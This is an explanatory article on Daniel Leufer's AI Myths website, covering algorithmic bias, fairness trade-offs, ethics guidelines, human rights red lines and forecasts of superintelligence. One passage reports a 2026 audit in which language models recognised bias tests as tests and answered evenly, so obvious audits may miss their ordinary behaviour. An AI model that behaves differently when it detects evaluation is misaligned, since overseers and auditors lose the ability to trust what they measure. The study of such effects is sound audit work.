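# Daniel Leufer, the AI Myths project and the EU AI Act

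## Who is Daniel Leufer, and how was AI Myths made and received?

Daniel Leufer is a philosopher and policy analyst in Brussels who works on the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on human rights. In 2020 he launched AI Myths, a website on eight common misconceptions about AI. He then worked on the EU AI Act, a law that the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the European Union adopted in 2024. He has a doctorate in philosophy from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and works for Access Now, an international digital rights organisation. According to his staff page, Access Now's *Daniel Leufer*, he is a Senior Policy Analyst and its Emerging Technologies Policy Lead, focusing particularly on AI, facial recognition and biometrics. He also sits on an expert group on the future of AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

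When Leufer writes about AI, he usually means machine learning. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules that the software follows. In machine learning, developers give the software many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts it until its outputs fit those examples well. To build a spam filter, for example, they would collect thousands of emails that people have already sorted into spam and ordinary mail, and let the software find the patterns of words that go with each. The filter depends heavily on those emails, so if they were all in English, it may do badly with Dutch.

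### The fellowship

Leufer came to Access Now through the Mozilla Open Web Fellowship, which he held from October 2019 to July 2020. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, developed the programme with the Ford Foundation, a large American charity. It was meant to place people who understand technology in civil society organisations, so that the organisations would learn about technology and the fellows about advocacy. Mozilla's *Cultivating Public Interest Technologists* introduces ten fellows for 2019–2020. One of them, the lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar, studied border surveillance with European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups to which Access Now belongs. Mozilla put the average stipend, with supplements, at $117,000 across its fellowships that ended in 2019.

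Access Now gives technical help to people whose digital rights are under threat, lobbies governments and companies, makes grants, and runs RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. In Mozilla's *Fellowships Host Organizations 2019/20*, Access Now asked for a fellow to do research that would sharpen its positions on automation and AI, mainly in the EU. The fellow's main contact would be its European policy manager, Fanny Hidvégi, who was also a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group advised the Commission and wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. As the fellow, Leufer therefore worked close to EU policymaking well before there was an AI Act.

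### Choosing the myths

The project goes back to RightsCon 2019 in Tunis. In Access Now's *Can we move beyond the AI hype to defend human rights?*, a blog post from August 2020, Leufer describes a "Solve my Problem" session there with people from civil society, international institutions, governments and companies. They wanted to coordinate their work on AI and human rights better, and found that they were all held back by the time they spent refuting the same misconceptions, such as the claim that any regulation of AI will kill innovation. The group brainstormed a list of the most harmful misconceptions, which fitted Leufer's proposal for the fellowship he was applying for at the time.

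Once he had the fellowship, Leufer published a call for wider input, Mozilla's *Dismantling AI Myths and Hype*, in which he explained why he thought the myths mattered. He argued that people cannot hold anyone to account for an AI system if they cannot find out what it does. Some of the obstacles are technical, since even experts struggle to interpret large neural networks (the type of machine learning system behind most recent advances), and some are legal, since companies protect their systems as trade secrets. He argued that hype also obscures what AI systems do, in a more mundane way. When an official promises to optimise social services with cutting-edge AI, most people will not realise that this may mean firing case workers and replacing them with an expensive proprietary system that looks for correlations.

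The call linked to a survey where respondents could rank candidate myths and add their own. Leufer also asked how to counter the myths and whom to work with. According to AI Myths' *The project*, the final eight were chosen based on the survey results and further consultations with the intended audience. Leufer says that "ethics washing", adopting voluntary ethical principles in order to look responsible and avoid binding law, was among the options with the most votes.

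This was a sensible way to choose topics, but it did not measure how common the beliefs are, because Leufer asked people which myths did the most harm, not whether they or anyone else believed them. The respondents were also unlikely to resemble the general public. Mozilla's launch announcement, *AI Myths*, describes him corresponding with "technologists, lawyers, designers, and other AI professionals" around the world. The eight myths are therefore best read as a list of the claims that frustrated specialists in 2019 and 2020.

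Several people helped turn the list into a website. Jessica Fjeld of the Cyberlaw Clinic at Harvard Law School supported the project from the beginning and brought in two law students, Rachel Jang and Kathryn Mueller, who worked on it from January to May 2020. Leufer calls their work "instrumental". Alexa Steinbrück, a software developer and artist with a degree in AI from the University of Amsterdam, built the site, and the graphic designer Zuzana Liptakova designed it. Steinbrück, Agata Foryciarz, Sarah Chander and Vera Tylzanowski reviewed the text, and Tylzanowski read all of it more than once. Hidvégi guided the project from start to finish.

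The site went live on 29 July 2020, during that year's online RightsCon. Leufer gave a short recorded talk about it there, followed by a live question session.

### The eight myths and how the site treats them

The titles of the pages are the myths themselves, so each one states something that Leufer disputes:

- AI has agency. Headlines credit software with feats, such as developing a vaccine, that people accomplish by using software as a tool.
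- AI = shiny humanoid robots. News stories about software come with pictures of robots, which mislead readers about what AI is and often repeat gender stereotypes.
- The term AI has a clear meaning. People use it for anything from email autocomplete to facial recognition, and can defend a dangerous use by pointing to a harmless one.
- Superintelligence is coming soon. Leufer thought that predictions of machines far more capable than the best human minds rested on confusions about intelligence and technology.
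- AI can solve any problem. Machine learning suits some problems and not others, and some of its supposed applications are pseudoscience.
- AI can be objective or unbiased. Leufer rejects the belief that a system is neutral because a machine produces the result.
- Ethics guidelines will save us. Voluntary principles give companies little reason to change, and Leufer prefers human rights law.
- We can't regulate AI. Against the warning that rules will kill innovation, Leufer argues that governments can regulate AI and should ban some uses of it.

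A typical page opens with two or three sentences on what it covers, followed by an essay with links to news stories and research. The page ends with a request for comments and missing resources, then a long bibliography with quotations or notes beside some entries. AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us*, for instance, begins with a consultancy's list of essential AI hires for 2019, on which an AI ethicist came fifth. It then counts the guidelines that companies and governments had published and sets out the main criticisms of them before arguing for an alternative. Its bibliography has separate groups of readings on human rights, on ethics washing and on attempts to build machines that reason ethically, a subject the essay deliberately leaves out.

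The reading lists include work that Leufer doesn't agree with. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* ends with one list of arguments against superintelligence and another of arguments and speculations in its favour, including papers by the philosopher David Chalmers and the mathematician I. J. Good. The essays themselves do take sides, often with jokes at the other side's expense.

Two pages include extra material. The page on robots lists especially bad pictures, sorts their faults into types and gives some guidelines for choosing better ones. The page on agency has a small tool that rewrites headlines to put people back into them. Mozilla's announcement gives the example of a real headline about whether AI would be better at governing than politicians. The tool replaces "AI" with "unelected people who hide behind a smokescreen of technology".

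The example works as a joke and makes the reader ask who would be in charge. But it also adds an accusation that was not in the original, so it is not simply a more accurate headline. Leufer gave a fairer example in his call for survey responses, where he suggested that instead of writing that an AI system has discovered a new type of drug, a journalist could write that researchers used machine learning to help speed up the discovery. That version credits the discovery to the researchers and leaves the reader to judge them.

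### Who used it

Much of the early publicity came from Leufer and his colleagues. AI Myths' *News* page lists his Access Now post, a podcast with the Slovenian digital rights organisation Državljan D, and another with Skynet Today, on which Steinbrück joined him. It also links to his opinion piece *Why We Need to Bust Some Myths about AI* (2020) in *Patterns*, an open-access Cell Press journal. The article gave the project a place in the academic literature, but Leufer was making the case for his own work, so it is little evidence of how others received it.

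Better evidence comes from people with no part in the project. The technology writer Marco Fioretti devoted a post, *The first thing to know about Artificial Intelligence?*, to recommending the site. He liked that it kept to eight myths, paired under the headings Representation, Definition, Governance and Usage. Three years after the launch, Alan Levine recommended the site's page about robot pictures in a post on CogDogBlog, his blog about the web. He was starting a tongue-in-cheek collection of such pictures and had found the page through Better Images of AI, a project that offers free alternatives to them and lists AI Myths among its readings. Levine's collection and the Better Images project are together close to what Leufer had hoped for in his original call, where he wrote of documenting the robot pictures and working with artists and designers on something better.

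The site has been used as a reference for longer than it was an active project. At the launch, Leufer called it "a live resource" that he would update in response to feedback, but in July 2026 its latest news item was still from 25 October 2020. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Myths* (2022), an entry in a directory of technology projects, now carries a notice that the project "has been put to rest". Leufer's hosts still mention the site when they introduce him, as the organisers of TU Delft's *Destabilize AI Seminar* (2025) did before a talk on how a digital rights organisation should respond when governments or others block chatbots.

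These recommendations show that some people who write or teach about technology found the site useful enough to pass on. They don't show how many people read it, and the site's news page gives no audience figures. A recommendation from someone who already shares Leufer's irritation with robot pictures also doesn't show that the site changed anyone's mind.

### Can debunking work?

Soon after AI Myths launched, an article titled "Myth-busting AI won't work" appeared, apparently in the technology news outlet ZDNet. The writer calls the project thoughtful and agrees that the myths are "laughably bad", but predicts that it will fail because people turn to myths when they have no other way to think about something unknown. Most people have no idea how AI works, the writer argues, so if someone takes a myth away, they have nothing to replace it with and will probably shrug and go back to it.

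The writer blames journalists for failing to explain the science, companies for making their systems look more sophisticated than they are, and researchers for rarely addressing the public. The writer thinks an explanation of AI should start with the computer as a machine that people built and use, and that anyone who understands this can see for themselves why AI has no agency. The writer also complains that Leufer's team collected ridiculous claims, apparently without asking ordinary people what they knew.

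This last complaint has some merit. The people who chose the myths were mostly specialists, yet Mozilla presented the site as a resource for "policymakers, activists, and everyday consumers". An everyday consumer who finds an essay on ethics guidelines, followed by dozens of further readings, may well feel that it is meant for someone else. *In Defence of Machine Learning* (de Saint Laurent, 2018) had already followed the order that the critic recommends, explaining the principles of AI, machine learning and neural networks to psychologists and social scientists before addressing four myths, including the myth that AI is neutral and objective.

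The critique is a rather unfair description of AI Myths, though. In his call for survey responses, Leufer had expected to refute some claims outright, such as the claim that neural networks work exactly like the human brain. By the launch he was more cautious. According to the site's account of the project, "in no case is there a simple, straightforward refutation", and the stated plan was to refute the obvious errors, introduce more complex perspectives and direct people to further reading. The pages largely keep to that plan. *AI can solve any problem*, for example, discusses which types of problem machine learning can solve and where it reaches its limits, which is at least a start on the explanation the critic wanted.

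The writer also objects that Leufer has cause and effect backwards, because the field's opacity produces the myths. But the claim on the site's home page is only that misunderstandings "contribute to" opacity, and Leufer had already named neural networks and trade secrets as other causes. The influence probably runs both ways. People who do not understand a system are easier to impress with hype, and the hype makes them less likely to ask how the system works.

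Experiments are needed to show whether debunking changes beliefs, and the critic cites none. The effect may also depend on the reader. Leufer wrote in his Access Now post that he wanted to help civil society organisations and "those shaping public policy". These readers have a professional reason to work through a long essay and often know enough to follow it. The prediction that readers will shrug is more plausible for someone who has only seen the headlines.

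In the same post, Leufer called debunking "just the starting point", since correcting a misconception does not stop a government from installing a harmful system. By then he was joining Access Now's permanent staff. When the EU began to negotiate its AI Act, Hidvégi told the European AI Fund, in *Interview with Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now*, that the organisation was lucky to have Leufer handling the file.

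## What does AI Myths say about objectivity and AI ethics?

Two of the eight myths are that a machine can decide without prejudice and that companies will behave well once they have adopted good principles. Leufer rejects both, and in each case he concludes that some systems should not exist.

The belief in objective machines still has official support. In July 2025 the US government issued an order telling companies that want to sell it AI systems to make them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Humphreys (2025) points out in *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias* that the same order dictates how those systems should discuss diversity programmes. He compares a language model to a flat map of the world, whose maker has to distort something.

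### How bias enters a system

AI Myths' *AI can be objective/unbiased* distinguishes two senses of the word "bias". In statistics, a bias is any systematic departure from a standard, as with a kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high, while in everyday speech it means a harmful prejudice. Statistical bias can be useful, since developers who know that their data is skewed may deliberately bias the system in the opposite direction. Leufer is mainly concerned with prejudice, and he discusses three sources of it that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton identified.

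The most familiar problem is biased data. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the model produced racist and sexist sentences.

Bias can also come from omission. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photo did worst on darker-skinned women, and one of the face datasets they discuss was about 77.5% male and 83.5% White. Leufer's other example is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts which children are at risk of abuse or neglect. Its data cover only families who use public services, so it effectively treats the children of wealthier families as safe. Leufer would rather the county ask whether such a sensitive decision needs software at all than fix this by collecting data on everyone.

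The last source is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. A video platform cannot measure whether a video is good, so it may count clicks instead, and conspiracy theories get a lot of clicks.

### The hospital algorithm

Leufer's best example of a bad proxy is from American health care. In October 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined commercial software that helps health systems decide which patients should get extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score, automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctor for consideration.

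The software predicted the cost of a patient's care, which the hospital used as a measure of need. It did not use race as an input, and its predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poverty and mistrust keep people away from doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

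Leufer reports that 17.7% of the patients selected for extra care were Black, and that without the bias the figure should have been 46.5%. Both numbers match the original study, but the larger one comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No real software could do this, because it would require knowing in advance how ill each patient would be. When the researchers trained replacement software on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the software predicted cost, and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost therefore nearly doubled the share, but left it well below the simulation's 46.5%.

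The study also suggests that doctors catch few such errors. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

### When an unbiased system does harm

Leufer's more radical claim is that removing bias may not help. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Julia Powles, in which training facial recognition on more faces of women of colour, to correct its poor accuracy on them, also makes it a better tool for surveillance. Accurate software is more useful to a racist police force or a government that wants to persecute a minority. Similarly, he argues that a "fair" algorithm for granting subprime loans might simply give more people loans that ruin them.

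AI Myths gives no documented case of accurate facial recognition being used for persecution, but its logical point holds without one. Fairness between groups concerns a system's errors, and a system can make few errors while doing something terrible. However, a population register or a telephone network could also be used for persecution, and few people would ban those. To conclude from the risk of persecution that nobody should build facial recognition, Leufer needs a further reason to think that the abuse is likely or that safeguards cannot prevent it.

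### Why fairness criteria conflict

Even people who only want to fix the errors have to decide what counts as fixed. Leufer mentions that researchers have proved some definitions of fairness incompatible, but he doesn't show how. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the clearest demonstration. It discusses COMPAS, a product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. The manufacturer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were true.

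Four quantities are needed to see why, each measured separately for each group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the software rates high-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the software rates high-risk anyway.

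They are tied together by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

It follows from counting people. Correctly flagged reoffenders are a share p × TPR of the group. For each one, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people flagged by mistake. Dividing the share of the group flagged by mistake by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

Now take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%, and software with a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 in both:

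| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Do not reoffend but rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, 80% of high-risk ratings are correct and the software flags 80% of reoffenders. Yet people in group A who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as those in group B. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping the PPV at 0.8 would mean flagging only 20% of its reoffenders. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. In the COMPAS data, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, and these figures may partly reflect where the police look for crime.

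This strongly supports Leufer's claim that no system is simply objective, because someone has to choose which errors to equalise. He goes further and asks whether fairness is the right framework at all, but the identity does not support that step. It applies equally to a judge who sorts defendants by intuition, so it is no reason to prefer the judge to an algorithm. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan, writing with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, conclude nearly the opposite, that algorithms are useful partly because they make such trade-offs explicit.

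### Are algorithms easier to fix than people?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers who exposed the hospital algorithm, makes the best case against Leufer's pessimism. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares that work with his earlier study of human employers. He and Marianne Bertrand sent out fictitious résumés and found that those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The study took months of faxing and waiting, and it did not show which firms were at fault. Testing the hospital algorithm, by contrast, was a statistical exercise, and fixing it looked feasible. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried having the software predict a mix of health and cost, the measured bias fell by 84%, whereas training employers to be less prejudiced has had modest effects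 at best.

Leufer grants that there is some truth in this, but cites a reply from Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. She says that algorithms may be easier to fix in theory, but almost no researchers, let alone the people the algorithms affect, have access to them. In Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019), she says that citizens have "no power to even examine or scrutinize these algorithms". The hospital study supports her point, since its researchers call their access to the software's predictions and data rare.

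The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. Mullainathan's optimism depends on "proper regulation, which we do not currently have", including stored training data and a well-funded agency of trained auditors. Leufer also wants audits and transparency. They mainly disagree about what should happen when a system fails an audit. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the hospital study, hoped that companies would check their products before using them on patients, and said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that medicine needs AI. Leufer thinks that some systems can't be fixed and should no longer be used.

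Since then, employers have begun to screen applicants with large language models, which anyone can test for bias by changing the name on a résumé. The results support Mullainathan more than Leufer might have expected. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment had found among large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most of those tested for gender favoured women. These preferences are also discrimination, but developers have evidently changed how these systems behave within a few years.

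In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found even less. They sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Their results also complicate the claim that software is easy to audit. When the models were shown several identical applications under different names, they always ranked them equal, and when asked what such a request was for, they usually described a test for bias. An obvious audit may therefore reveal little about ordinary use. The researchers also ran disguised comparisons, which the models rarely described as tests. In hiring, these ruled out a penalty as large as one reported in earlier work, but they were not sensitive enough to do so for lending and triage. Being listed first helped a candidate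 about as much as any demographic difference the researchers measured.

Other experiments have found larger gaps by changing the setting:

- Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic details such as a company's name, its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, and telling the models not to discriminate did not solve the problem.
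- In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), researchers removed names from résumés written for Singapore. The 18 models they tested could still infer ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies, and Chinese and Caucasian men did better than Malay and Indian women.
- In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), researchers varied the wording of job adverts and found that some wordings lowered the scores of women or non-White candidates. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's group, which a real application might not contain.

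These studies suggest that language models no longer show a consistent preference for White men when only the name changes, but that bias can return when details of a particular employer's set-up are added. That makes O'Neil's point about access more important, because outsiders can test the model but not the employer's instructions and cut-offs. Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced the bias by editing the models' internal calculations, but this requires access to those internals.

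Name-swapping also misses the kind of bias the hospital study found. The hospital software never received a patient's race, so changing the race on a record would not have changed its output. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a measure that would detect this kind of bias. It compares how similarly qualified members of different groups fare, whether or not the decision-maker considered the group, and it applies to decisions by both people and software.

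### Why Leufer does not trust ethics guidelines

If someone has to choose between kinds of fairness, it matters who chooses. Many companies and governments have responded with ethics guidelines. On AI Myths, Leufer distinguishes between ethics as something developers do and ethics as a way of governing an industry. He has no objection to developers consulting an ethicist or testing their products for unfairness, but he denies that voluntary principles can replace law.

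Leufer's evidence begins with the number of AI ethics guidelines. A 2019 survey led by Anna Jobin found 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 sets of principles and found eight common themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency, fairness, human control, professional responsibility and the promotion of human values. Leufer thinks that companies agree so readily because agreeing has no consequences for them, and that they would argue fiercely over the word "fairness" if it had legal consequences. Northpointe and ProPublica, for example, could both have signed a principle of fairness and still disagreed about whether COMPAS was fair.

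Leufer then considers the motives behind AI ethics guidelines. They multiplied at about the time companies began to fear regulation, though he admits he cannot be certain the two are connected. The best-known accusation of ethics washing came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the High-Level Expert Group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines. He said that industry had dominated the group and weakened the text. His membership of the group gives the charge weight, but he had also lost those arguments, and AI Myths does not include a reply from the other members.

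Leufer argues that ethicists inside a company have limited power, whatever anyone's motives. They can improve a product but can hardly tell the company to abandon it. He thinks abandoning the product is the only right advice for Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, and that such advice would probably not count as "constructive feedback at a team meeting".

The philosopher Lundgren gives a good answer to the complaint that ethical guidelines are vague in *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023), though he is responding to another critic, Luke Munn, not Leufer. He argues that vague principles are only the top layer of such documents. One set of guidelines that he helped write has more than 70 detailed requirements, including one to weigh a system's performance against how well people can explain its decisions. Where fairness criteria conflict, guidelines can require developers to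 choose one and tell the public which.

It does not answer the complaint about enforcement. Lundgren agrees that guidelines have no force on their own, but says that other institutions should provide it. Standards bodies can turn guidelines into technical standards, and governments can base laws on those. He also points to the CE mark, which manufacturers use to certify that their own products meet European requirements, but those requirements are legally binding. Leufer could accept nearly all of this, because he objects to guidelines as a substitute for regulation, while Lundgren defends them as a step towards it. In the EU, at least, the 2019 guidelines did not stop the Commission from proposing a law two years later.

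### Human rights and red lines

Leufer proposes human rights law instead, mainly for a moral reason. Google's first AI principle was to proceed where the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". He asks who would get the benefits and who would suffer the harm. A company that does the weighing itself will probably overvalue its own gains, and even an honest calculation could justify serious harm to a few people for a small benefit to many. Human rights start from the idea that some harms are unacceptable whatever the benefits. Courts and other human rights bodies also have long experience of deciding what a word like "privacy" requires.

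This leads him to the idea of a red line, a use of AI that is banned no matter how accurate or well managed the system is. His main examples are biometric surveillance and predictive policing. He cites E. Tendayi Achiume, then the UN's special rapporteur on racism, who called for an immediate moratorium on the sale and use of surveillance technology and for bans where a technology cannot meet human rights standards.

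Leufer draws too sharp a contrast between human rights and ethics guidelines. He cites the 2018 Toronto Declaration, which Access Now published with Amnesty International, as an early application of human rights to machine learning, but Lundgren cites it as an example of guidelines that call for transparency and audits. A declaration based on human rights is no more binding than one based on ethics. Human rights treaties are binding, but mainly on states, so a government usually has to pass a law before they constrain a company.

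A bigger difficulty is that human rights law also weighs interests against each other. The ban on torture in the European Convention on Human Rights is absolute, but the rights most relevant to surveillance are not. A state may interfere with privacy or freedom of assembly if it has a legal basis and the interference is necessary and proportionate to an aim such as preventing crime. This differs from a company's cost-benefit analysis because the state must justify the interference and an independent court can overrule it. EU law also forbids any restriction that destroys the essence of a right. Judges applying these tests could still find facial recognition disproportionate in a shopping street but acceptable in the search for a kidnapped child.

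Leufer can therefore argue for red lines better from human rights law than from ethics guidelines, but the law does not specify which uses to ban. To defend a complete ban, he has to show that hardly any use would pass the test or that the exceptions would be too easy to abuse. The second argument is probably stronger for surveillance in public places, because cameras installed to find one missing child can record everyone who walks past.

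## What did AI Myths say AI could not do, and how has that held up?

Leufer would ban some systems even if they worked perfectly, so his case for red lines does not depend on how capable AI becomes. But five of the other myths concern what AI is and can do, and AI has changed enormously since 2020. The page on superintelligence has held up worst, the warnings about predicting people's lives have held up better, and the advice about agency fits some of today's systems but not others.

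### Superintelligence

AI Myths uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as "intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many general domains. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else, so it is not superintelligent. Leufer thought all AI in 2020 was narrow in the same way. Each system did one task, was typically useless for any other, and could fail if the rules changed slightly. General AI, a machine that could do or learn any task a human can, was only an aspiration, and nobody was close to building it. The site's page on agency adds that more data and computing power would not be enough, and that nobody had "any kind of roadmap".

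The main target is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by 2029. His measure was the Turing test, in which a machine must convince a tester in a typed conversation that it is human. Leufer replies that a system that passed would most likely have been designed for that one task, so passing would not show general intelligence.

He takes the deeper argument from François Chollet, a machine learning researcher who holds that intelligence is always specialised. A human brain transplanted into an octopus's body would probably fail miserably, so adding computing power does not simply make a system "more intelligent". Chollet also argues that brainpower is not what holds people back, since people with exceptionally high IQs are not solving the world's major problems. An AI with a superhuman brain would therefore probably achieve no more than a clever person.

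Chollet's last argument is against the "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's idea that a machine able to design better machines would set off a runaway process. He says people have long used their tools to build better tools without any explosion, because progress meets growing obstacles, or "exponential friction". Leufer concludes that AI will probably improve hugely, but gradually. He grants that nobody can definitively refute speculation about superintelligence, but adds, partly as a joke, that nobody can rule out a superintelligent alien overlord on its way to Earth either.

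The claim that only narrow AI exists is now false. Alexa Steinbrück, who built the site, implicitly accepts this in *Talking about ‘AI’* (2026) by contrasting "traditional narrow AI" with general-purpose models, which perform a wide range of tasks. Leufer was also wrong to expect that a machine that passed for human would be built just to fool a tester. Developers built chatbots for more than that, and the same models also write software and prove theorems. But he was right that a convincing conversation does not prove human-level intelligence.

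The strongest evidence against Chollet's argument about brainpower comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge published a formal proof the same day. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

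So more problem-solving ability can settle major outstanding problems, at least in mathematics. But Chollet's friction is weakest in mathematics, because a proof doesn't need a laboratory, planning permission or agreement from voters. Leufer's own examples of problems that computing power would not solve were economic inequality and the climate crisis, and we can learn very little about those from the Riemann hypothesis.

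Whether an intelligence explosion is likely depends on which of these AI research resembles more. The strongest recent evidence that AI research is speeding up comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. Anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and his colleagues calculate that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

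They now all expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would come close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, although his definition requires AI to be better by a wide margin.

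These forecasts depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. The group responded by moving its forecasts earlier, but the surprise is also a reason to trust the model less. Simpler extrapolations also support the forecasts, giving dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One of them relies on workers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and the group admits these reports may be too optimistic.

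The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the best current version of the friction argument. In 2026 he responded to a chart showing how much of Anthropic's research had been automated, and wrote that it did not imply that an intelligence explosion or superintelligence was close. He argued that handing tasks to AI does not automate the whole process, and that even automating the whole process would not guarantee faster progress. His precedent is software engineering. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and deliver software only moderately faster. He expects people to remain the bottleneck because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task.

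This is a better argument than the octopus argument because it draws on what happened when companies automated something. METR's estimate challenges it, though, because the estimate concerns the pace of progress and not just the number of tasks that AI does. Narayanan also argues that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect, which gives him a reason to doubt METR's figure but also makes it hard for him to show that progress has not accelerated.

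Other informed people still disagree widely about how soon AI might surpass human experts. Naam argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that no explosion was imminent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion hosted by Patel, Ege Erdil gave a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI Futures Project forecaster, put the chance at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, although he grants in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities.

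The claim that superintelligence is coming soon may still prove wrong, but it no longer belongs on a list of misconceptions when the sceptic in a debate gives superintelligence a one in five chance of arriving within about two years.

Chollet seems to object more to how the industry is pursuing artificial general intelligence than to the goal itself. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), published in October 2026, featured his remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by "five to 10 years" through the industry's focus on large language models. The remark implies that research can move closer to general intelligence, whereas AI Myths had reported him rejecting the concept as misleading. Steinbrück is also still sceptical, and thinks a new "AI winter", a period of disappointment and falling investment, is looming because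 larger models alone no longer bring progress. The results of autumn 2026 count against that prediction. Her article includes a comment from Leufer, but it is about terminology, not superintelligence.

### Can machine learning solve any problem?

AI's recent results in mathematics are astonishing, but even they do not support the myth that AI can solve any problem. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe how OpenAI tried about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372 of them. Of those results, 63% were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted.

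The more useful question is which problems suit machine learning. AI Myths answers it with a classification from Narayanan:

- **Perception.** The system has to recognise something, and there is a right answer to check against. Examples are transcribing speech or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. With enough good data, machine learning does this well.
- **Automating judgment.** The system learns from examples of decisions that people have made. It can filter spam because people mostly agree on what spam is. It cannot learn to recognise good literature in general, only what certain readers like.
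- **Predicting social outcomes.** The system has to predict, for example, who will commit a crime, do well in a job or neglect a child. People may disagree about how to define the outcome, and much of what will cause it is unknown or has not happened yet.

The classification has no obvious place for proving a theorem or writing a program. Its underlying idea still helps explain why AI became so good at mathematics, which has a clear standard of success. OpenAI supplied complete computer-checkable proofs for 42% of its results.

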